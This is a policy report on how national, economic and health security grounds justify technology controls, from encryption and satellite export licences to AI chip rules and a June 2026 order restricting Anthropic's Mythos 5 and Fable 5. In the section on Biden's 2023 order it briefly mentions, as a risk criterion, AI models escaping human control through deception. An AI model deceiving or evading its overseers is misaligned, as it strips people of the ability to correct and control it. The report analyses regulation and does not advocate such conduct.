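# National security, economic security and public health as grounds for regulating technology, and what they mean for frontier AI

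## The three grounds and what each lets a government do

A government that wants to restrict a technology normally has to name a public interest that the restriction serves. American law often lists these interests together, as in "security, national economic security, national public health or safety". Each is a ground, an interest that a law allows officials to act on. National security is the protection of the state and its people against hostile or military threats, although statutes define it differently or not at all. Economic security is the protection of the supplies, industries and technologies that a country depends on. Public health, which lawmakers tend to pair with safety, is protection from disease, injury and dangerous products. Governments have relied on these grounds to control encryption, satellites, telephone networks, nuclear plants, pathogens and medicines. In June 2026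 the United States relied on national security to cut off access to two artificial intelligence (AI) models. The ground a government chooses largely determines which statute it uses, and the statute determines which official acts, what procedure applies and whether a judge is involved.

### From power grids to AI models

The phrase developed in stages. President Bill Clinton's *Executive Order 13010* (1996) set up a commission to study threats to "critical infrastructures" such as electricity, banking, water and emergency services. It described these as systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on "the defense or economic security of the United States". Health was not yet a separate ground, though the order covered ambulances and hospitals' emergency work. A second Clinton directive, in 1998, referred to systems essential to the "minimum operations of the economy and government",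 according to the Congressional Research Service's history, *Critical Infrastructure* (2026).

Congress added public health and safety to national and economic security in October 2001, six weeks after the September 11 attacks, as part of the USA PATRIOT Act. The Act's definition of critical infrastructure, now in the U.S. Code's *Critical infrastructures protection*, covers physical or virtual systems and assets so vital that losing them would be debilitating for any of these interests, or for several at once. The definition gave the government little power. Congress created a centre to model how infrastructure fails, authorised $20 million for its first year and otherwise relied on partnership with the private owners.

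The phrase turned out to be very broad, because almost anything can affect security, the economy or health. In 2003 President George W. Bush issued a directive that spelled out the harms in more detail. *Critical Infrastructures* (Moteff, 2011) lists them, from casualties on the scale of a weapon of mass destruction to damaged public morale. The Department of Homeland Security then asked the states to nominate assets that qualified, without giving them a standard method. According to the Congressional Research Service, the department's database grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, including petting zoos and water parks. Officials later used thresholds for deaths, economic loss, length of evacuation and effects on national security to decide which assets belonged on a priority list, which held 1,404 assets by May 2021.

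President Joe Biden carried the phrase over to AI in October 2023. In *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which appeared in the Federal Register, he defined a "dual-use foundation model" by five conditions:

1. The developer trained it on broad data.
2. It generally uses self-supervision, which means that it learns by predicting parts of its own training data and does not need people to label examples.
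3. It has at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.
4. It is applicable in a wide range of contexts.
5. It performs very well, or someone could easily modify it to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to the interests in the phrase.

The first four criteria are mostly matters of fact. The fifth requires a judgement about danger, and Biden gave three examples. A model might make it much easier for non-experts to build or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, or escape human control through deception. A model with safeguards against misuse could still meet the definition. The definition mainly determined which developers had to report to the government, a duty Biden based on the Defense Production Act.

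In 2001 the phrase was used to define infrastructure that needed protection. Biden's 2023 order adopts that definition and, two entries later, uses the phrase again to define AI models that people may need protection from. A power grid qualifies because people would suffer if it stopped working, whereas an AI model qualifies because its use could harm them. The newer definition also sets a lower threshold. It requires only a serious risk, rather than a debilitating impact if the asset fails, and a serious risk is easier to assert about a technology whose effects nobody has yet seen.

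Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it as item 59 of 78. NIST, the federal standards agency, still has the order's definition of *dual-use foundation model* in its glossary, but the entry imposes no duties.

Trump's order on advanced models, *Executive Order 14409* (signed 2 June 2026), rests on national security alone. Under it, the director of the National Security Agency decides which systems are "covered frontier models" based on their ability to carry out cyber operations. A model that could greatly help someone build a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a shift from AI safety towards AI security. The order also keeps the older,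 protective use of national security by directing officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain these models to defend themselves.

### The European list

The European Union chose to protect different interests in the AI Act, its general law on AI. EU lawmakers say the Act aims for a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, and they count democracy, the rule of law and the environment among those rights. The Act adds a category called systemic risk for the most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines the term at point 65. A systemic risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches many users or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm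 to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model into the products that other firms build on it.

The European definition and the American phrase both include health and safety. Public security, the European term, is close to national security but sounds more domestic. Economic security is missing from the European definition. The nearest thing to it is the requirement of an effect on the market, which concerns how far a model has spread, not whether Europe depends on foreign suppliers. Fundamental rights have no counterpart in the American phrase. If a widely used model led thousands of employers to reject applicants of one ethnic group, a European regulator could explicitly call that a systemic risk, while an American official would have to make a strained argument that it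 endangered security, the economy or public health.

### Dual-use, frontier, weights

"Dual-use" comes from export control, where it describes items with both civilian and military applications, such as lasers, sensors and aircraft electronics. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson and Kerr, 2021) lists dual-use goods as a class of restricted exports separate from weapons. Biden's definition broadened the term, because a model could qualify without any military use, for example by deceiving the people in charge of it. In AI policy the term now covers civilian technology with military or otherwise harmful uses.

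A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. Companies that signed the AI Seoul Summit's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* (2024) adopted a definition of this kind, which compares a model with the most advanced ones in existence. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it a moving benchmark and puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly in the lead. A relative definition is awkward for a regulator because a model can drop out of the category when a competitor releases a better one, even though it is as dangerous as before.

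Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it responds to a request. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Most customers never have a copy. They send requests through an application programming interface (API) to the developer's servers, which run the model and return only the answer. This lets the developer keep records, filter requests and close accounts. The developer gives up these controls when it hands over the weights. If it publishes them, creating what NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, calls an open foundation model, it has no practical way to get them back.

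This difference mattered in June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell its users' nationalities, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). It could do so because the weights had never left its servers. Export control law, however, developed around things that cross borders. Rozenshtein thinks it fits model weights most cleanly and doubts whether using a model remotely is an export at all. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the step from controlling transfers to controlling use as unprecedented.

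### How a ground becomes a power

Congress usually starts by naming the ground in a statute; naming it in a speech has no legal effect. An official then makes a finding, which is a formal conclusion that the facts meet the ground. The finding allows the government to use a legal power, and a court may later review what the official did.

Section 232 of the U.S. *Trade Expansion Act of 1962*, which rests on national security, shows the sequence unusually clearly. The Secretary of Commerce investigates imports of an article, consults the Secretary of Defense and has 270 days to report whether the imports "threaten to impair the national security". If the Secretary finds that they do, the President has 90 days to decide whether to agree. A President who agrees may "adjust the imports", must do so within 15 days of deciding to, and must give Congress written reasons. The President has no power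 under the section without that finding. The Secretary must also publish the report, apart from classified and proprietary material, so that importers can see the reasoning.

Other statutes require much less of the government. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law most likely behind the Anthropic order, lets the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement on a single company through a private "is-informed" letter, with immediate effect. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* points out that the government published neither the order nor its reasons nor its legal basis. Commerce can also remove the requirement by letter. Two weeks after the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, and those partners no longer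 needed a licence, according to the letter quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. By the end of June he had lifted the restrictions on both models, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

The fourth step varies most. A company that objects to a federal decision ordinarily sues under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge ask whether the agency followed the required procedure and had adequate reasons. Congress exempted nearly all export control decisions from the Act's requirement to consult the public on new rules and from its provisions for judicial review. An exporter can still argue that the department violated the Constitution or exceeded its authority under the statute, but those arguments are harder to win than a claim that the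 department had too little evidence. The Center for American Progress, a persistent critic of the Trump administration, accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model, but wants Congress to guarantee judicial review whichever power the president uses.

### One model, three routes

A hypothetical case shows how the three grounds differ in what they let a government do. An American company trains a model that finds flaws in software and sells online access to it in the United States and Europe. The model runs on imported servers. Security teams use it to repair programs, but a hostile army could use it to break into them. At a hospital in France, an automated scan by the model stopped a set of infusion pumps, and a patient was seriously harmed.

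The Commerce Department handles the case on national security grounds. The U.S. Code's *Statement of policy* directs export controls at items that would make a "significant contribution to the military potential" of another country, to the detriment of American security. A neighbouring section gives the department power over exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a country. If the department treats use of the model as an export and sends an is-informed letter, the French hospital and every other foreign customer lose access that day, without anyone having looked at the pumps. American customers keep their access, including any who are criminals. The company can apply for a licence or try to change the department's mind, but it is unlikely to win in court. The letter would have achieved almost nothing if the company had published the weights a month earlier.

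On economic grounds, the government could use Section 232 to restrict the imported servers. The Secretary of Commerce would investigate whether American factories can supply enough of them and how foreign competition is affecting jobs, skills and investment. The formal ground is still national security, but Congress told officials to recognise "the close relation of the economic welfare of the Nation to our national security", so economic harm counts as evidence for a national security finding. The likely result is a tariff or a quota, which could take just over a year to arrive. The model would work as before, but at a higher cost. Economic reasoning can also favour the company. Congress has written into the U.S. Code that national security requires American leadership in science, technology and manufacturing, and an official who accepted that might want the model sold to as many foreign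 customers as possible.

The injured patient matters only under the third ground, health and safety. European law offers the clearest example. Under the European Commission's published definitions, serious harm to a person's health makes the episode a "serious incident", regardless of intent. The French market surveillance authority, which polices product safety, could then consider withdrawing the system, which keeps it from reaching new customers, or recalling it, which takes it out of service for existing ones. For a model on distant servers, recall means disabling customers' access. Either measure could apply to a system from any country, and neither would affect American users. The company could contest both in the French courts.

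The company would need a different defence in each case. In Washington, it would argue that its filters work, or that rival models can find the same flaws, as Anthropic did in June 2026. It would contest the tariff with figures on server production. In France, it would probably send an engineer to examine the pumps.

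## Export licences: encryption, satellites and navigation signals

The is-informed letter is a shortcut through a licensing system that dates from 1940, when Congress let the president restrict exports of military equipment. Congress added civilian goods in 1942. It kept some of the controls after the war, at first because the war had destroyed much of the industry and farming of Europe and East Asia, and foreign demand was pushing up American prices. The Cold War later became another reason. Under the Export Control Act of 1949, officials could restrict an export to protect the domestic economy, further foreign policy or guard national security. Fergusson and colleagues, in their history for the Congressional Research Service, trace the modern system to those purposes.

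### Two lists and a licence

An exporter must first determine which of two lists covers the product. The State Department keeps the Munitions List under the Arms Export Control Act. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps the Commerce Control List, which covers dual-use goods, software and technology, along with some less sensitive military parts. In doubtful cases the State Department decides. Almost everything on the Munitions List needs a licence, whoever the buyer is and whatever the purpose, while whether a Commerce item needs one depends on the destination, the buyer and the use.

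The exporter next classifies its product using the Commerce list, where each entry has a number, a technical description and a reason for control, such as national security or crime control. A manufacturer of industrial lasers finds the entry that matches its product, then checks whether the reason for control applies to the country it wants to sell to. The same laser might need a licence for India but not for Canada. Even an unlisted product may need a licence if it is going to a foreign army or to a buyer on the Entity List, the government's register of foreign organisations and people it considers a threat to American security or foreign policy. The register had 1,644 entries in 2020.

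If the laser does need a licence, the manufacturer applies to BIS, which has nine days to decide the case, return it, ask for more information or pass it on. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy may all review it. Each has 30 days to recommend approval or refusal, and a department that doesn't reply is treated as having no objection. Disagreements go through three committees of increasingly senior officials and can end with the president. The committees must finish within 90 days of the application, although some requests pause the count, and the president has no deadline.

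Fergusson and colleagues report that in 2019 only 0.4 per cent of American exports by value, worth $6.3 billion, required a licence. BIS handled 32,993 applications for physical goods, approved about 85 per cent and refused about 1 per cent. It returned most of the rest because they were incomplete or unnecessary. The low refusal rate is weak evidence of leniency, since exporters can often tell which applications would fail and don't submit them. BIS also attaches conditions to many approvals.

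Under the deemed-export rule, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. If a chip company in Texas would need a licence to send a design to China, it also needs one before a Chinese engineer in its office opens the file. The definition of a foreign person in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* (2021) excludes permanent residents and some other protected groups, such as refugees, so the engineer's immigration status can determine whether the company needs a licence. Chinese nationals accounted for about 44 per cent of the deemed-export licences that BIS reviewed in 2019.

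### From COCOM to Wassenaar

Refusing an American company an export licence achieves little if a German or Japanese company will make the same sale. In 1949 the United States and its main European allies therefore set up the Coordinating Committee, or COCOM, to stop agreed lists of goods from reaching the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. Any member could block another's sale, but the members never fully agreed on how strict to be. American controls went further than COCOM's, and by the late 1960s American companies were complaining that they lost business to allied competitors and that the Soviet bloc got the goods anyway.

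Congress responded in 1969 by requiring officials to explain why they restricted something that other countries also sold. A version of this test, known as foreign availability, still applies to items that Commerce controls, but the Munitions List has no equivalent. If BIS denies a company a licence, the company can appeal by showing that buyers can get enough of a comparable product elsewhere.

COCOM dissolved in 1994, after its main target, the Soviet bloc, had collapsed. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, dates from 1996 and has 42 members, including Russia and other former adversaries. Members agree on common lists of controlled goods and technologies and tell each other about certain sales, but each government makes its own licensing decisions and none can veto another's.

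### "Emerging and foundational"

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gave the Commerce controls a permanent legal basis. The earlier statute had lapsed for most of the previous 25 years, and presidents had kept the controls running by declaring a national emergency. Fergusson and colleagues call the 2018 Act the first export control statute to treat economic security explicitly as part of national security. The Act therefore requires Commerce to refuse a licence if the sale would significantly harm the American defence industry, for example by eliminating the jobs of people whose skills the Pentagon relies on.

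The Act also requires the president to run a continuing process to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are on neither list but are essential to national security. Officials must consider how far other countries have developed them, whether controls would slow American research, and whether controls would keep the technology from spreading. They must also give the public a chance to comment. Commerce must then impose controls, at a minimum requiring a licence for exports to countries under an American embargo. Arms embargoes count, so this includes China.

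The trade-law article *BIS looks to ease path to export controls on critical technologies* notes that Congress did not define "emerging" or "foundational". In November 2018 BIS asked for comments on 14 broad fields, including artificial intelligence, robotics and biotechnology. Companies urged it to be specific, and by mid-2021 the controls covered narrow items such as software that automates the analysis of satellite maps and a type of disposable chamber for growing microbes. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, complained that Commerce had still not implemented the law, according to *Export controls on emerging and foundational technologies still not in place*. Licensing officers need an exact description of a product, which is hard to write for a technology that is still taking shape.

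The duty to consult the public is unusual because export controls are generally exempt from public comment and ordinary court review, although a company facing a civil penalty still gets a hearing (U.S. Code, *Administrative procedure*, 2024). The exemption is much older than the Act and appears in almost the same words in the 1979 law (U.S. Code, *Administrative procedure and judicial review*). Congress kept it in 2018, although the Administrative Conference, a federal body that advises on how agencies should work, had called it unnecessary and recommended repeal in 1991. The Conference did accept that judges should take care not to burden foreign policy.

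### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. After the Second World War nearly all the customers were governments and armed forces, and the United States put every encryption product on the Munitions List. The market began to change in the 1970s, when IBM engineers developed what became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) and academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets two strangers communicate secretly without first sharing a secret key. The government adopted DES for its unclassified data in 1977. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, tried to slow the research. One of its employees warned a professional society that a talk by Stanford researchers could break export law, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996).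 The researchers consulted the university's lawyers and gave the talk.

The government found it easier to control encryption products than professors. The fullest account is Diffie and Landau (2005), *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*. Whitfield Diffie was one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, and both he and Landau worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company that stood to gain from looser rules. They explain how an export law came to limit what Americans could buy. A typical American computer company made more than half of its sales abroad. It had to build security into a product from the start, and a separate, weaker version for foreigners was expensive to make and made it clear to those customers that they were getting an inferior product. Strong encryption therefore became scarce at home too. Munitions licences also took weeks or months and required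 the seller to name the final customer, which a company that sold through dealers often could not do.

The government tried to separate civilian from military products by the length of the key. Each extra bit in a key doubles the number of possible values, so a 40-bit key has 2^40, or about a trillion. In 1992 the NSA, the Commerce Department and a software company, RSA Data Security, agreed on quick approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits. A personal computer of the time could try every 40-bit key in about a month. A 56-bit key, the length DES uses, takes 2^16 (about 65,000) times as long. Diffie and Landau compare the method to classifying guns by calibre and think it was bound to fail, because encryption good enough for a billion-dollar bank transfer is also good enough for a top-secret message.

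President Clinton's *Memorandum on Encryption Export Policy* (1996), issued in November, argues that encryption used abroad could damage national security and foreign policy, and that international criminals could use it to threaten people's safety. Foreign companies also sold encryption, but in an order of the same day, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (1996), Clinton determined that American exports could do harm even where comparable foreign products existed. He also determined that neither the public nor the courts could examine the evidence without exposing classified information. He then exempted encryption from the foreign availability test.

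The argument was stronger than its critics admitted. An agency that sorts through millions of messages benefits if most people use the weak encryption that comes with their computers, even if a careful spy can buy something stronger. Diffie and Landau themselves explain that interception equipment must identify messages worth recording in a fraction of a second, and that widespread encryption, even of the 40-bit kind, would overwhelm it. But the evidence was sealed, so exporters could not check whether the benefit was real.

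Clinton's two documents also moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce list. This brought less freedom than it appeared to, because officials would still review most exports case by case and the Justice Department gained a vote on licences. Posting encryption software on an open internet site counted as an export unless the person posting it took precautions against foreign downloads. A printed book containing the source code remained exempt, but the exemption did not cover the same code on a disk.

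The Bureau of Export Administration, now BIS, carried out the move in *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996). The rule allowed companies to export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to build or market "key recovery" systems, which would let officials with legal authority read a message without the user's knowledge. Each company had to submit a business plan and show every six months that it was meeting its milestones. The government was using export permission to influence what companies designed.

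### The retreat of 2000

Few customers wanted a product with a built-in way for the government to read their messages. They had already ignored an 80-bit standard of that kind in 1993. In September 1998 the administration relaxed the rules for 56-bit products generally, but by then users around the world had come to expect 128 bits. Experts had also disagreed with the administration. In 1996 a National Research Council panel concluded, in a study requested by Congress, that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. Of the panel's 16 members, 13 had security clearances.

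In 1998 American negotiators persuaded the Wassenaar members to exempt mass-market products only if their keys were no longer than 64 bits. This implied that members would control stronger products, though each government could still apply the agreement as it chose. Allied support weakened soon afterwards, when Europeans learned more about Echelon, an American-led network that intercepted commercial communications. Many concluded that the Americans were spying on their companies, and governments that had disagreed about encryption now wanted more of it. In Washington, a bill to loosen the controls had passed five House committees, and Daniel Bernstein's lawsuit over the right to publish code was going badly for the government.

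The administration gave way in September 1999. Under the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), companies could sell encryption of any key length to private users almost anywhere after a technical review, and could ship 30 days after filing a complete request unless the agency objected. They could also sell retail products to foreign governments. People who published free source code only had to tell the agency where it was. The government kept its restrictions on seven countries it accused of supporting terrorism, and still required a licence to sell more specialised products to most foreign governments, which were the NSA's main targets. When the European Union freed trade in encryption among its members and close partners, the United States matched it in the agency's October 2000 *Revisions to Encryption Items*, which ended the 30-day wait for the EU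 and eight other countries. BIS later deleted the key-recovery exception as obsolete.

Diffie and Landau attribute the defeat of the export controls mainly to the internet, which created demand for encryption and made software hard to contain, and to open-source programming, which let foreign programmers add strong encryption to systems that had left the United States without any. The Pentagon also influenced the outcome, because it wanted to buy ordinary commercial software with good security, and companies had little reason to build that while they could not export it. Yet Diffie and Landau also judge that the controls succeeded for forty of their fifty years, and this judgement deserves weight because both had an interest in the opposite conclusion.

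### Satellites

Commercial satellites moved the other way, from the Commerce list to the Munitions List. In February 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built communications satellite crashed just after lift-off. Engineers from the satellite's manufacturer, Space Systems/Loral, helped investigate, and members of Congress came to fear that such help was improving China's missiles. In October 1998 Congress ordered all satellites and their parts moved to the Munitions List in March 1999. Because Congress did this by statute, no president could reverse it alone.

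The Munitions List also gave European satellite builders a reason to avoid American components altogether. Under Commerce Department rules, a foreign manufacturer can usually re-export a product without a licence if controlled American parts make up no more than 25 per cent of its value. Under the Munitions List, a single American part of any value is enough to require State Department approval. The company that is now Thales Alenia Space marketed satellites as free of American parts, and China launched several. The company dropped the line in 2013, after the State Department found that an American supplier had wrongly classified parts used in the satellites.

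Industry estimates put the American share of the commercial satellite market at roughly three-quarters in the mid-1990s. A decade later, estimates ranged from a quarter to a half, depending on whether they were based on exports, orders or revenue. Manufacturers blamed the controls. The timing fits, and the satellites without American parts show that some buyers changed supplier because of the rules. But the telecommunications crash after 2000 also cut orders sharply, and European companies were merging and improving. So few large satellites are sold each year that a handful of contracts can change the percentages. The controls probably explain part of the fall, most clearly among customers who wanted a cheap Chinese launch, but the market figures cannot show how large a part.

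In April 2012 the Defense and State Departments told Congress that most communications satellites could be taken off the Munitions List without harming national security. In January 2013 Congress restored the president's power to move them, but kept the ban on exports to China. Commerce took over export licensing for most commercial satellites in 2014. Fergusson and colleagues note that the 25 per cent allowance still does not apply to certain satellite re-exports, and that since 2018 Commerce has not been able to approve a disputed satellite licence if most of the other departments object.

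### Navigation signals

The Global Positioning System (GPS) posed a different problem because anyone with a receiver can use its signal from space. Export officials treated receivers as munitions if they could work at the height and speed of a missile, but ordinary receivers were on sale around the world. Under a policy called Selective Availability, the Defense Department deliberately added errors to the civilian signal these receivers used, which could put a position off by up to about 100 metres. Military receivers could remove the errors.

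Other parts of the government undermined the policy. During the 1991 Gulf War the Pentagon switched the errors off because it had too few military receivers and many troops were carrying civilian ones. By the mid-1990s the US Coast Guard was broadcasting corrections to help ships near the coast, which cancelled most of the error for anyone in range. Clinton ended the policy in May 2000, which made civilian receivers about ten times more accurate overnight. He said the military could now deny the signal in a particular region instead.

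That did not stop other powers from building their own systems. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite of GLONASS, now Russia's system, in 1982 as a military rival to GPS, so it is a poor example of a reaction to the degraded signal. European governments approved funding for Galileo in 2002, two years after the degradation ended, largely because they did not want to depend on a system that the American military could restrict. China launched its first BeiDou satellites in 2000 and completed a global network in 2020. Both Europe and China cared more about who could turn the signal off than about how good it was. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, see foreign users of American AI models in a similar position.

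### Where controls have held

Encryption controls worked best when a few manufacturers sold machines mainly to governments. The United States then accounted for a little over half of the world economy, so a company that lost a foreign sale lost little, and COCOM gave the allies a way to refuse the same buyers. Software is harder to control than machines, which customs officers can stop at the border. Nobody can recall a program that thousands of people have copied, and a loose group of volunteer programmers has no head office for officials to contact.

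American export rules drove satellite customers away because European governments did not apply the same rules, even though satellites are physical goods that only a few companies build. GPS had a single supplier, so the United States did not need its allies' agreement until other governments were willing to pay for their own satellites, which took Europe and China many years. During that time, the United States kept an advantage that export licences could not have given it.

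Congress accepted the case for allied agreement on export controls in 2018. American policy under the U.S. Code is that multilateral controls are the most effective, and that officials should limit unilateral ones to protecting specific security and foreign policy interests. The Secretary of State must propose that the relevant international group control each newly identified emerging or foundational technology. If the group has not listed the technology after three years, American officials may consider whether national security justifies keeping unilateral controls, but the provision does not require them to end those controls.

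## Export licences applied to AI chips, model weights and running models

Advanced AI chips were a more promising target for export controls than encryption software because they are physical objects that very few companies can make. In 2022 Nvidia, an American company, designed most of the chips that AI developers wanted, and TSMC manufactured them in Taiwan with the help of American machines and software. The Commerce Department could also control chips that never entered the United States, because its rules cover some goods made abroad with American technology. Officials later extended the same licensing law to AI model weights and, in June 2026, to the use of a model over the internet, which is the case the law fits least well.

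### Chips defined by numbers

In August 2022 the department sent is-informed letters to Nvidia and AMD, requiring licences for sales of their best chips to China. On 7 October it followed the letters with a public rule, which also restricted machines for making advanced chips and required Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese factories produce such chips. Japan and the Netherlands, home to the main foreign makers of chipmaking machines, introduced their own limits in 2023.

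The rule restricted chips based on their processing score and link speed. The processing score is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Link speed is how fast the chip exchanges data with other chips, which matters because developers train a large model on thousands of chips at once. A chip needed a licence only if it scored at least 4,800 and had a link speed of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia kept the score high but slowed the link to make the H800, which it sold to China. In October 2023 the department dropped link speed from its test and lowered the permitted score for many chips to just under 2,400. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368.

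| Nvidia chip | Processing score | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence required from 2022 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | No licence required until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No licence required until April 2025 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | Case-by-case licensing from January 2026 |

The H20 also had very fast memory, which made it good at running trained models. The department stopped its sale in April 2025 with another is-informed letter. HSF Kramer, a law firm, says the department is using these letters increasingly often. By August President Trump had agreed to allow H20 sales again if the government received 15 per cent of the revenue. In December he announced that Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200, with 25 per cent going to the government. The legal ground was still national security, although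 these payments do not reduce the chips' military usefulness.

China then discouraged its AI companies from buying the H200 because it wanted them to use Chinese chips. BIS also became less active against individual buyers. As of July 2026, it had added nobody to the Entity List since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, according to Center for Strategic and International Studies figures cited by S&P Global (2026).

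### How far behind China is

The controls have not stopped Chinese companies from building strong models. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that the American lead shrank while the restrictions tightened, perhaps because scarcity pushed Chinese developers to build cheaper models and give the weights away. They point to OpenRouter, a service that passes programmers' requests to the model of their choice. Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2 per cent of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61 per cent of the traffic among its top models in 2026. But these figures measure popularity more than capability, and they leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

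Other evidence suggests that the chips mattered. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, told an interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. DeepSeek trained its breakthrough model, V3, on about 2,000 H800 chips, so its success owes something to the gap in the first rule that left those chips unrestricted.

In July 2026 British and American government testers measured the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a new Chinese model whose developer planned to publish the weights. Woodward and Rogoyski report the results. On 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser, K3 never managed the most serious kind of attack, while the best closed models averaged 20. The testers also used a simulated company network that took 32 steps to break into completely. K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for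 the leading American models, but it finished the attack once in ten attempts. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have got the same results from them.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that China was about six months behind. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* cites both his estimate and the view of Anton Leicht, of the Carnegie Endowment, that no other country is close to the United States in chip production or data centres. The six-month estimate does not show what would have happened without the controls. The controls probably did more to limit how many experiments Chinese companies could run and how many customers they could serve than to stop any one company from training a good model.

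### The AI Diffusion Rule

The chip rules left two obvious gaps. A Chinese company could rent restricted chips in a third country, or buy them from smugglers there. And anyone who stole the weights of an American model would have the benefit of the chips that trained it. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, his administration tried to deal with both in the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. For chips, it sorted countries into three groups, which commentators called tiers:

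1. The United States and 18 close partners, including Britain, Germany and Japan, could buy chips with few restrictions.
2. Most other countries, including India, Israel and Poland, faced a national limit of roughly 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, with larger allowances for companies that met security conditions.
3. China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo could expect refusal.

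The rule created category 4E091 on the Commerce Control List for the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, each a single addition or multiplication. Thirty thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, would take a little over three months to do that many. A company would need a licence to send such weights abroad, with exceptions for companies based in the first group of countries. Published weights were exempt, as was remote use, which does not give customers the weights.

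A computing threshold has the same advantage as a key length in encryption, because a developer can find out before training whether the rule applies. But De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, notes that a developer can stay just under the threshold, that better methods get more capability out of the same computing power, and that a little extra training at the end can make a model more dangerous without putting it over the threshold. She would keep the threshold to decide which models to examine more closely, and then test what those models can do.

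On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Just Security, Commerce objected that the rule would have stifled innovation and burdened companies. Officials promised a replacement, and Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* described options ranging from stricter worldwide licensing without tiers to controls aimed at smuggling centres in Southeast Asia. In June 2026 the government was still relying on a policy of not enforcing the old rule, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department therefore had no working rule on model weights when it decided to restrict a model.

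### The order of 2 June

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company gave it only to a few dozen organisations, for defensive work. Trump prepared an order on such models, called off the first signing because he did not want to slow the industry, and signed a scaled-back version on 2 June.

This order, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to a covered model. The government would have access for up to 30 days before the developer released the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Officials would help choose these partners. The public release could come later.

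Trump added that nothing in the order's section on frontier models authorised "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This disclaimer applies only to that section. Under the order's closing provisions, agencies keep every power they already have under other laws, and the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. So a company that received an export control letter could not have used the disclaimer as a defence.

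### Nineteen days without Fable

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both are the same underlying model. Fable, the public version, has strong filters against misuse for hacking, while Mythos has fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners.

Anthropic received Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It required an "individually-validated license" before any foreign national could access either model, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's report of the text. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published that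 evening, announced that it would take both models offline for everyone.

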